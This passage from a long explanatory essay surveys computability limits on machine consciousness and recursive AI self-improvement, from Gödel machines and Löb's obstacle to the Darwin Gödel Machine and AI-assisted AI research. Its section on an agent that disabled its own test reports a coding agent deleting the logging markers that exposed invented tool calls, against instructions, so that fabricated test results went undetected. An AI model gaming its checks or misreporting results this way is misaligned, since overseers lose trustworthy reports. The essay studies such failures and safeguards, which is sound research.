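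Hameroff and Penrose suggest that simple "proto-conscious" events have always been part of the universe, and that the brain organises them into full conscious moments. This amounts to a new basic law linking collapse to experience. Such a law may exist, but someone could equally propose one linking computation to experience. The law also doesn't depend on uncomputability, since entirely random collapses could also come with experience. The theory therefore makes two claims, that collapse is uncomputable and that it produces awareness, and either could be true without the other.

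Even if a computer could do everything a person can, that would not prove it was conscious either, because B might be true. *Integrated information theory* is a worked-out example of such a view. It holds that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system physically affect one another, and measures this with a quantity called Φ. A system in which signals only travel forward, without loops, has a Φ of zero. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a system can produce any pattern of inputs and outputs that a system with loops can. If the theory is right, two machines could behave identically even though only one was conscious. The theory is controversial, but building a machine that behaves like a person would not by itself refute it.

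### The Gödelian objection to conscious machines

Campero and colleagues classify 14 objections to the idea that a digital computer could be conscious. They sort the objections by level and by strength. The level depends on whether the supposed obstacle is what a system can compute (level 1), how it computes it (level 2) or what it is physically made of (level 3). The weakest objections (degree 1) are that consciousness does not depend only on computation, which does not rule out a conscious computer. Degree 2 objections are that a conscious computer would be very difficult to build, and degree 3 objections are that one is impossible.

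The Gödelian objection is at level 1 and degree 3. It claims that consciousness requires an ability that no digital computer can have. The objection that consciousness depends on quantum properties is at level 3, because it concerns the physical material. Orch OR combines the two, so evidence for one part can easily look like support for the other. If the experiments on microtubules showed that consciousness depends on quantum states in tubulin, they would support the objection at level 3 but would not affect the Gödelian one.

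The Gödelian objection to machine consciousness needs two premises. The first is that human minds have an uncomputable ability, which Lucas and Penrose tried to prove. The second, which receives much less attention, is that nothing can be conscious without that ability. Campero and colleagues define consciousness broadly, to include the taste of chocolate and the pain of a scraped knee. Small children feel pain long before they can follow Gödel's proof, and most adults never study the proof.

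Penrose holds that genuine understanding requires awareness. This does not establish the second premise, because it does not imply that awareness requires understanding. Computers that cannot understand might still be aware, as an infant may be aware without understanding. To exclude this, Penrose needs the further claim that every kind of awareness depends on the same uncomputable process. Orch OR includes that claim, but Gödel's theorem does not support it.

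The objection also applies only to digital computers. If Penrose is right that a physical process in the brain produces awareness, engineers might one day build a device that uses the same process, and position C gives no reason to deny that it would be conscious.

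## The argument that undecidability limits recursive self-improvement

An AI system that designs its own successor has to judge whether the successor is better. That usually depends on what the two programs will do, and by Rice's theorem no program can determine this for every program. Some writers conclude that recursive self-improvement must stall or depend on outside help. They argue that no machine can recognise every improvement, that no machine can prove a successor's reasoning sound, or that no program can make another containing much more information than itself. The theorems behind these arguments are correct, so the dispute is about how much they limit self-improvement.

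### No program accepts exactly the improvements

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, describe self-improvement as a loop in which one program proposes changes to an AI system and an automatic gate, such as a set of tests or a second AI system, accepts or rejects each change. They idealise the gate as a *certifier*, a program V that takes the current agent `p` and a candidate `q`, always stops, and answers "accept" or "reject". V is *sound* if it accepts only improvements, and *complete* if it accepts all of them.

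To keep the proof simple, they score agents very crudely. An agent scores 1 if it stops on input 0 with output 1, and otherwise it scores 0. Let `p` be an agent that stops with output 0. A program can obtain its own text, so a programmer could write this candidate:

```
program q:
    if V(p, q) = "accept" then output 0
    else output 1
```

If V accepts `q`, `q` outputs 0 and is no improvement, so V is not sound. If V rejects `q`, `q` outputs 1 and is an improvement, so V is not complete. So no certifier is both sound and complete. The same construction works for any score that depends only on an agent's behaviour and ranks some agent above another. The candidate runs V, then behaves like the worse agent if V accepts it and like the better agent if V rejects it.

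Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the impossibility follows from Rice's theorem. Their proof adds a specific candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted. They compare this candidate to AI systems that learn to satisfy an evaluator instead of doing the task well.

A sound certifier has to reject `q`, but the loss is small because it can accept an equally good program that simply outputs 1. A machine can fail to recognise some improvements and still make others that are just as large.

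A machine also doesn't need to judge every candidate, since it only has to find a good one. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a *searcher*, which reads the program that generates the list of candidates and must return an improvement whenever the list contains one. Suppose the list consists of one special candidate followed by endless copies of the current agent. The special candidate computes what the searcher will return from this list. If the searcher will return the special candidate, that candidate outputs 0 and is no improvement. Otherwise it outputs 1 and is the only improvement on the list, so the searcher has failed to return it.

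This proof depends on the rule that the searcher must choose from the list. The current agent in the proof is known to output 0, so a searcher that could write its own programs could return one that outputs 1.

Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate could toss coins and was wrong about any pair of agents at most a third of the time. Another program could follow every possible series of tosses, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept whenever that probability was at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete certifier without any randomness, which is impossible. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists.

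Moser and colleagues say that their theorems do not constrain a gate that consults a human, because such a gate is not a computable procedure. A candidate program cannot run a human reviewer as a subroutine. But if a program could in principle simulate the reviewers and everything they rely on, the decisions of a committee that always answers within a week would be computable, and some candidate would defeat the committee. People escape the theorems in principle only if something like Penrose's view of the brain is right, though they may still do well in practice because nobody can construct the candidate that would defeat them.

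### What a time limit restores

The result changes if the score counts only what an agent does within a time limit. Suppose an agent scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within *T* steps, and there are finitely many proposals. A searcher can run the current agent and each proposal for *T* steps and return the first proposal with a higher score. If it also limits the time spent generating each proposal, it always stops. It returns only real improvements, and it finds one whenever the proposals include one.

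The special candidate no longer causes trouble, because it would have to run the searcher, which takes more than *T* steps, so it cannot finish in time and scores 0. The limit can differ between agents, as long as the gate can calculate it in advance. Lean proofs of this result and of the theorems on certifiers and searchers accompany the paper.

The guarantee covers only the bounded score, which can rise even as the agent becomes able to solve fewer tasks overall. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks and counts only answers that arrive within a time limit. The first version of the agent solves all ten tasks, but too slowly. Each update makes the agent solve one more task in time and give up on another.

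| Version | Solved in time (bounded score) | Solved too slowly | Solved at all (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The gate accepts every update because each one raises the bounded score. With 2*k* tasks, that score rises from 0 to *k* while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*. No candidate in this example refers to the gate or is designed to deceive it.

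The loss could also come much faster, since in the first round the gate would accept a version that solved one task in time and failed the other nine. But every task solved in time also counts toward the true score, so the true score can never fall below the bounded score, which keeps rising. This guarantee would not hold if the gate sometimes accepted wrong answers as correct. If users need their answers within the time limit, the slow answers were worth nothing and the bounded score is the right measure.

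Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests from time to time with a longer limit, which in this example would reveal the loss. Scores can mislead in practice as well. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between coding agents' benchmark scores and their potential to improve themselves further.

These theorems rule out a gate that is right about every possible candidate. Moser and colleagues themselves say that the theorems do not imply that self-improvement is impossible.

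### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

A gate that rejects every change is sound but useless. A more useful sound gate accepts a change only when it has a proof that the change is beneficial. Schmidhuber designed a self-improving machine on this principle in *Gödel Machines* (2003).

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial program and whatever its designers know about the environment. They also specify a *utility function*, usually the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life, taking into account the resources used by computation. While the problem solver deals with the environment, the searcher tries out programs that write proofs, looking for a proof that switching to a particular new program at a stated time would bring more utility than keeping the old one. When it finds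 one, the machine runs the new program, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber argues that every such change is the best available, not just a local improvement, because keeping the old program includes continuing to search for better changes. A proof that switching is better than keeping the old program therefore also shows that switching is better than waiting for whatever the searcher would find later.

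He assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but a consistent system can prove false statements. If the axioms described the environment wrongly, the machine could prove that a harmful change was beneficial. The conclusion requires true axioms, and no proof from those axioms can show that they describe the world correctly.

The machine has to pass over every useful change whose benefit it cannot prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof is too long for its time and memory. Moser and colleagues prove that, for their simple score, any gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. For example, take an agent that would output 1 if it ever stopped but runs forever. Replacing it with a program that outputs 1 immediately is an improvement, but proving this requires proving that the old agent never stops. A sound gate that recognised all such improvements would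 recognise every program that runs forever, and so would solve the halting problem.

Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine encounters only a limited number of events in its lifetime. Many benefits may also be easy to prove, because the machine needs to know only which of two utilities is higher, not what they are. For example, if a change doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines and takes negligible time to make, it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile without calculating any utilities. Similarly, if an environment rewards a machine for repeatedly pressing a lever, a short proof could show that the machine should abandon a long set-up phase and start pressing.

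Finding the proofs is the greater practical difficulty. The initial searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs, and a program's share shrinks exponentially with its length. If programs are built from ten possible instructions, a 30-instruction program gets about 1/10³⁰ of the time. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal because the delay is a constant factor that doesn't depend on the difficulty of the problem, but here the constant is about 10³⁰. Even if the program needed only 30 steps to write its proof, a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second might take around a million years to finish it. The machine may replace its searcher with a faster one, but only after the slow one has found a proof that the replacement is worthwhile.

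Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) object in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* that the machine can never get beyond what follows from its first axioms, because it may replace them only with theorems it has derived from them. This is not quite right, because one of the machine's instructions turns the current contents of its memory, including new inputs, into theorems, so it can learn facts about the world that its axioms did not imply. But it has no way to adopt a mathematical principle that it cannot already prove, such as the consistency of its own axioms.

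That gap may affect even the faster proof searcher. Finding proofs sooner helps only if their conclusions are true, and by Löb's theorem the machine cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

### Trusting a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in a 2013 draft on *tiling agents*, which are agents that build successors with the same goals and the same way of reasoning. Suppose that an agent acts only when it has proved, in a formal system F, that the action serves its goal. It considers building a successor that would follow the same rule but think much faster. The agent cannot work out every future action of the successor in advance, since otherwise it would gain little by building one. It therefore has to reason in general terms:

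1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved in F that the action serves the goal.
2. Whatever F proves about actions and the goal is true.
3. So everything the successor does will serve the goal.

By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove step 2 only for statements that F already proves. Under this rule, it could not approve even an exact copy of itself.

The agent could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Suppose the goal is for some program never to do a certain forbidden thing. A consistent system with enough arithmetic never proves a false statement of this kind, so the agent only has to prove that the successor's system is consistent. In the series PA, PA₁, PA₂ and so on from the section on Lucas, each system proves the consistency of the one before. An agent that reasons in PA₃ can approve a successor that uses PA₂. That successor can approve one that uses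 PA₁, which can approve one that uses PA, which can approve only a successor that uses an even weaker system.

Starting with a stronger theory only postpones the end of the chain. An agent that uses PA_ω can prove that PAₙ is consistent for any whole number *n*. It could choose a successor that uses PA₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, but the same problem would return about a million generations later. Ordinals have no infinite descending sequence, so every such chain ends. Each successor can also prove less than its maker could, so it is not clearly an improvement even if it thinks faster.

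The obstacle is serious for anyone who wants a proof that an AI system's goals will survive every later change, but it does not prevent the changes themselves. An AI system with a less strict rule could build a more capable successor without such a proof, and the successor might work well or badly.

### Ways round the obstacle

One proposal is to let the successor think but not act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the first agent can then consider the successor's judgements one at a time, without having to affirm in advance that they will all be correct. For example, it can check a proof the successor has found and accept the conclusion without relying on any general claim about F. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean that only some parts of the code may be rewritten. But the original agent has to approve every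 action, which limits how much it gains from a faster successor.

For successors that do act, the same paper adds to arithmetic a notion of which statements an agent may assert. The resulting system can prove that whatever it proves may be asserted. But it cannot also prove in general that whatever may be asserted is true, because it would then prove its own soundness and Löb's theorem would apply again. This gives the first agent a reason to regard the successor's actions as permissible by its own standards, which is weaker than a proof that they will achieve the goal.

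A comment on *seeking collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about tiling agents, suggests keeping the highest level of the learning algorithm fixed while everything below it becomes very powerful. The highest level then never has to approve a replacement for itself. This avoids the problem by giving up part of recursive self-improvement.

Another option is to weaken the agent's knowledge of itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the obstacle to three assumptions about an agent's ability to reflect on its own beliefs, which are the first three in the argument that McCullough suggested to Chalmers. An agent that doesn't satisfy one of these assumptions avoids the contradiction but understands its own reasoning less well.

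Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues proposed in 2013 to replace proofs with probabilities. A reasoner that knew its own probabilities exactly would face a version of the liar paradox. The paradox uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "the reasoner's probability for L is below 1/2". A probability below 1/2 is contradictory because the reasoner would know it and so be certain that L is true. A probability of 1/2 or more is also contradictory because the reasoner would know it and so be certain that L is false.

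Their solution is a principle of *probabilistic reflection*, which lets the reasoner know its probabilities to within any margin, however small, but not exactly. Whenever one of its probabilities lies strictly between two fractions, the reasoner is certain that the probability lies between them. It can then give L a probability of exactly 1/2. It is certain that this probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or in any narrower range around 1/2, but it is not certain whether the probability is below 1/2. Christiano and his colleagues proved that one can assign probabilities to all mathematical statements in a way that satisfies this principle, but no program can compute such an assignment.

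A program can compute the prices in logical induction, the market in mathematical statements described earlier. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that these prices come to reflect confidence in the market's own later prices. Suppose we use today's prices to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given that its price on a certain later day will be above 70 cents. In the long run (again with no guarantee of how soon), this estimate is at least about 70%, even though the program has not yet done the computation that would justify the later price.

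*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) raises the same question about a procedure that estimates quantities from arguments that fall short of proof. A procedure that trusted itself would raise an estimate after learning that a good argument for a higher one exists, even without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to forbid this, according to the paper, but nobody can investigate the question properly without a clearer idea of how the procedure would work.

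The probabilistic results make it doubtful that Löb's theorem permanently prevents a reasoner from trusting its successors, since trust can be reasonable without proof. But the results do not give engineers a practical way to check a successor.

### The limit on algorithmic information

A program that prints its successor without any input is a description of that successor. The successor's Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that prints it) is therefore at most the program's length plus a small constant.

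The limit rises only slightly over many generations. The original program, the number *n*, and a short instruction to repeat the process *n* times are enough to specify the *n*th successor. Writing *n* takes about log₂ *n* binary digits, so after a billion generations the successor's complexity can exceed the original's length by only about 30 binary digits plus a small overhead.

Hegelich and colleagues argue that an isolated machine cannot keep becoming more intelligent, because a system with a fixed starting state and fixed rules cannot generate the new information that open-ended intelligence needs. They add that joining finitely many such systems together does not help, and that intelligence can keep growing only with a lasting external memory.

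But complexity does not measure ability. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a trillion bits and is useless, while a short program can list every theorem of ZFC.

Complexity also does not measure running time. For example, a short program could in principle play perfect chess, but it would take far too long to run. If it could finish and store the best move for every position in a table, a second program could play perfectly by looking up each move. The table would have hardly more algorithmic information than the short program. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, is a practical example. Apart from the random choices made during training, its training program determines every number in the final network, yet the trained network plays far better than the untrained one.

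The limit also disappears as soon as a machine receives data from outside. A gigabyte of new text, experimental results or even coin tosses can add as many as eight billion binary digits. The proposed external memory therefore removes the limit only if it also records information from outside the system. If the agents write everything in it themselves, the agents and the memory together form another fixed system with the same limit.

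The argument does restrict one kind of ability. A program that correctly determines whether each program up to a given length halts must be about that long itself, so an isolated machine whose original program has a billion digits cannot turn itself into one that does this for all programs of up to two billion digits, however long it runs. But it can still become much faster and solve many problems it previously had no time for.

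### Stronger claims about self-certification and introspection

Two papers from 2026 draw broader conclusions. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines artificial general intelligence relative to a family of tasks, how often each task occurs, how performance is scored, and limits on resources such as time and memory. He uses Rice's theorem to argue that no program can determine for every agent whether that agent meets the definition. He concludes that plans for recursive self-improvement are "ill-posed" if they rely on an agent to certify its own general intelligence or its successor's.

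Rice's theorem does not apply so directly, because it concerns programs that may run forever, and all of Majumdar's agents have fixed resource limits. If the tasks also end after a fixed number of steps, a certifier can often run an agent on them and work out its score. Moser and colleagues prove this for agents that interact with an environment, provided that there are finitely many actions and observations and that a program can compute the probabilities and rewards as fractions. If there are infinitely many tasks with computable frequencies, a program can still estimate the average score to within any chosen margin by testing the most frequent ones. Certification may be undecidable for some definitions of the tasks, but Majumdar's proof does not show that it is undecidable for all agents of the kind he describes.

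He also argues that because no procedure certifies every agent, an agent cannot certify itself. But a self-improving system needs to judge only the successors it considers, and it can favour designs that are easy to check.

The other paper, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), starts from an observation by John von Neumann, who thought that machines below a certain complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build others at least as complex. He used "complexity" to mean roughly what a machine can do, not the length of its description, so the limit on algorithmic information does not contradict him. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conjecture that AI systems have a similar "introspection threshold". To cross it, a system must contain a description of itself and a way to run that description, so that it can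 simulate itself for a limited time, evaluate the result and modify its own code. They think no available evidence shows that current language models have crossed it, partly because the models are not known to have access to their own weights.

They prove that a system needs this structure if it can make any chosen edit to any part of its code. One such edit is the empty edit, which changes nothing but still requires the system to produce its complete code. A finite program cannot contain a literal copy of itself, so it must store a description from which it can rebuild the whole, as programs that print their own text do. The proof assumes that nobody gives the system its own code and that the system computes the edits itself.

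That first assumption often fails, since a program on an ordinary computer can read the file that contains it. Zhang and colleagues agree that such a program does not need the special structure, but they count the file as outside help. That affects whether the program is called autonomous, but it gives no reason to think the program will stop improving. A system could also improve a great deal without being able to edit every part of itself.

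Zhang and colleagues state that crossing the threshold does not guarantee better performance either. They prove that a program with the right structure can eventually turn itself into any program, but in their proof it does so by working through all possible programs in order, regardless of quality. They also use Rice's theorem to show that no evaluator can recognise every improvement. They report that many existing systems stop improving after a few rounds of self-correction, but this evidence comes from experiments with language models and does not follow from their theorems.

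## Whether self-improvement needs proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Engineers have had more success with systems that make a change and then test it. The theorems in the previous section neither guarantee nor rule out that such a system will improve, so its progress has to be measured.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known example comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It improves a coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The agent rewrites its own tools and instructions, but the language model stays fixed. Each round has four steps:

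1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at first contains a single simple one. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts some programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

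After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on 50 tasks, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Scores often drop like this when researchers pick the best of many candidates on a small test, because luck usually raises the winner's score a little.

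Many of the changes were simple. The original agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, while a later version could replace part of the text. Other versions made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. Zhang, Hu and colleagues think it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes like these are beneficial, because the effect depends on how the language model responds, and a tool that looks useful can confuse it.

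The system could tolerate many failures. Only about half of the new agents in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only higher scores would have rejected both.

The researchers also ran weaker versions of the system to find out which parts mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
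| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, there was almost no progress. The third row matters most for recursive self-improvement, because in that version the agents improve but the agent that modifies them does not. That version still gained 19 of the 30 percentage points on SWE-bench, so ordinary trial and error accounts for most of the improvement. Recursion added about 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. The Polyglot difference is probably not due to luck, since scores varied by only a few points over three runs of the full system.

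Some of the improvements carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the original. But the best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, scored little more than one point above the original with either of two Claude models.

### An agent that disabled its own test

In another experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to fix a specific fault. When its input was very long, the language model sometimes generated reports of passing tests that it had never run. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Agents scored up to 2 points for avoiding the fault.

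One agent scored 1.67 without cheating, partly by deleting invented tool calls from the output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could then invent results without the test detecting them. The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the functions were visible.

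The impossibility proofs in the previous section use a candidate that predicts the gate's verdict and does the opposite. This agent did something simpler. The test relied on a log that the agent could edit, and a better test could have avoided that mistake.

### A successor that also edits its method of improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change the step that turns test results into instructions for the next change or the rule for choosing parents, both of which people wrote. The system also relies on programming skill being useful for self-modification. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

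Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed some of these restrictions. They combined the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes into one program, all of which the system can edit. On Polyglot, the new system's gains were comparable to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, although they had not designed it specifically for coding. It also improved at reviewing papers and at designing rewards for training robots. In the process, it added a lasting memory and a way to track its performance.

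These additions were also useful on a new task. Systems that had developed on paper review and robotics were good at producing agents to grade solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, and a further test showed that nearly all of this advantage came from the part that proposes changes. This is better evidence of learning to improve than a rising score on one benchmark. However, the language models, the tests and (in the main experiments) the method of choosing parents were still fixed, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

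Other systems have higher reported scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3% for a later system on the same 60 SWE-bench tasks. These systems used different language models, so the scores don't show which method of self-improvement is best.

### AI's share of AI research

AI companies also use their models to help develop new ones, which could lead to much larger improvements than changes to an agent's tools. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of this work its model Claude does. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any human. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development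 in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

The company compiled these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that almost all evidence on the subject depends on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

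The index also measures who does the work, not how much faster it goes. Spending figures don't measure speed either. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. The researchers must find the agents worth the money, but the chart does not show what the company discovered by using them.

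### Whether the feedback sustains itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. In their model, better training methods produce more capable AI, which makes research more productive and so leads to better methods. The answer depends on whether each cycle adds more than the last.

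Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. Their estimates imply that doubling the efficiency of training methods adds about 4.5 points to the index, and that each further doubling takes about twice as much research effort as the last. So the self-improvement loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research productivity, which requires a gain of roughly 15% per point. They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. At that rate, 4.5 points raise productivity by only about 50%, and each further round adds less.

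They acknowledge that the estimate is very rough. They assume that training methods become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. With that figure, their formula gives a threshold of about 7% instead of 15%, so 9% would be enough. They also think the 9% has been rising. In a separate note, two of the economists, who work at the research organisation METR, say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

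Fast progress alone would not show that AI self-improvement sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model and finds that progress can be rapid for other reasons, such as companies continuing to add resources. The feedback can also become self-sustaining before anyone sees progress accelerate.

### What slows the loop down

Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data and computing power as possible bottlenecks. Computing power is needed for experiments, for training and for running the AI researchers themselves. The paper cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Ideas may also become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

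A test by METR gives some idea of how hard improvements already are to find. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions.

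Human review is another limit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces code faster than people at Anthropic can check it. The company describes this as an example of *Amdahl's law*, the principle that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. If review took a quarter of the original time, for instance, writing code instantly would make the whole process at most four times faster.

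Undecidability is not on any of these lists. This is only weak evidence that it does not matter, because economists look for things they can measure, and one could argue that engineers need so many experiments because no program can predict what every other program will do. A halting oracle would help, since an engineer could write a program that trains a model and stops only if the model beats a certain score, then use the oracle to find out whether the program would stop, without training the model.

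But an ordinary computer can answer that question too, because the training run has a fixed length. The engineer only has to run it and look at the score. The engineer is short of time and computing power, and would still be short of both if some very slow method could decide the halting problem.

### Errors that tests miss

The better argument for proof is about safety. A system that learns by trial and test can recover from a bad change if somebody notices it and the damage is reversible. The program `g`, which guesses that another program runs forever unless that program stops, can be wrong for a long time without doing any harm. If an AI system deletes a hospital's records or copies itself to computers outside its developer's control, the damage may be irreversible.

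Tests are poor evidence against rare disasters. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 similar cases. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million cases would take about three million tests without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to cases like those in the tests, and a more capable successor may meet very different ones.

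Small risks also add up over many rounds. If each new version has a 1% chance of introducing a serious flaw that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such flaw in 100 versions is about 63%. A flawed version may help to write and test the next. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, self-improvement could make the problem worse over successive generations. This could go unnoticed if, as in the previous section's example, the benchmark score rises while the agent solves fewer tasks.

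Developers can monitor their systems as well as test them. Mint reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's monitor analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents and blocked about one in 47,000. Another automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people see about 50 of them. Monitoring on this scale may catch many errors, but developers cannot tell from the number of blocked actions how many harmful ones got through.

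Proof would be valuable for narrow claims, such as that an agent cannot alter the log its testers rely on. The agent that removed the markers could not have cheated that way if the logging code had been outside its reach. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest something similar, an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest. Proving that a new version is better overall is probably unrealistic, because nobody can define "better" precisely enough.

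A check that requires such proofs will reject some harmless changes, but engineers can often rewrite a rejected change so that it is easier to verify. Löb's theorem makes it much harder to prove that a successor's judgement will remain trustworthy.
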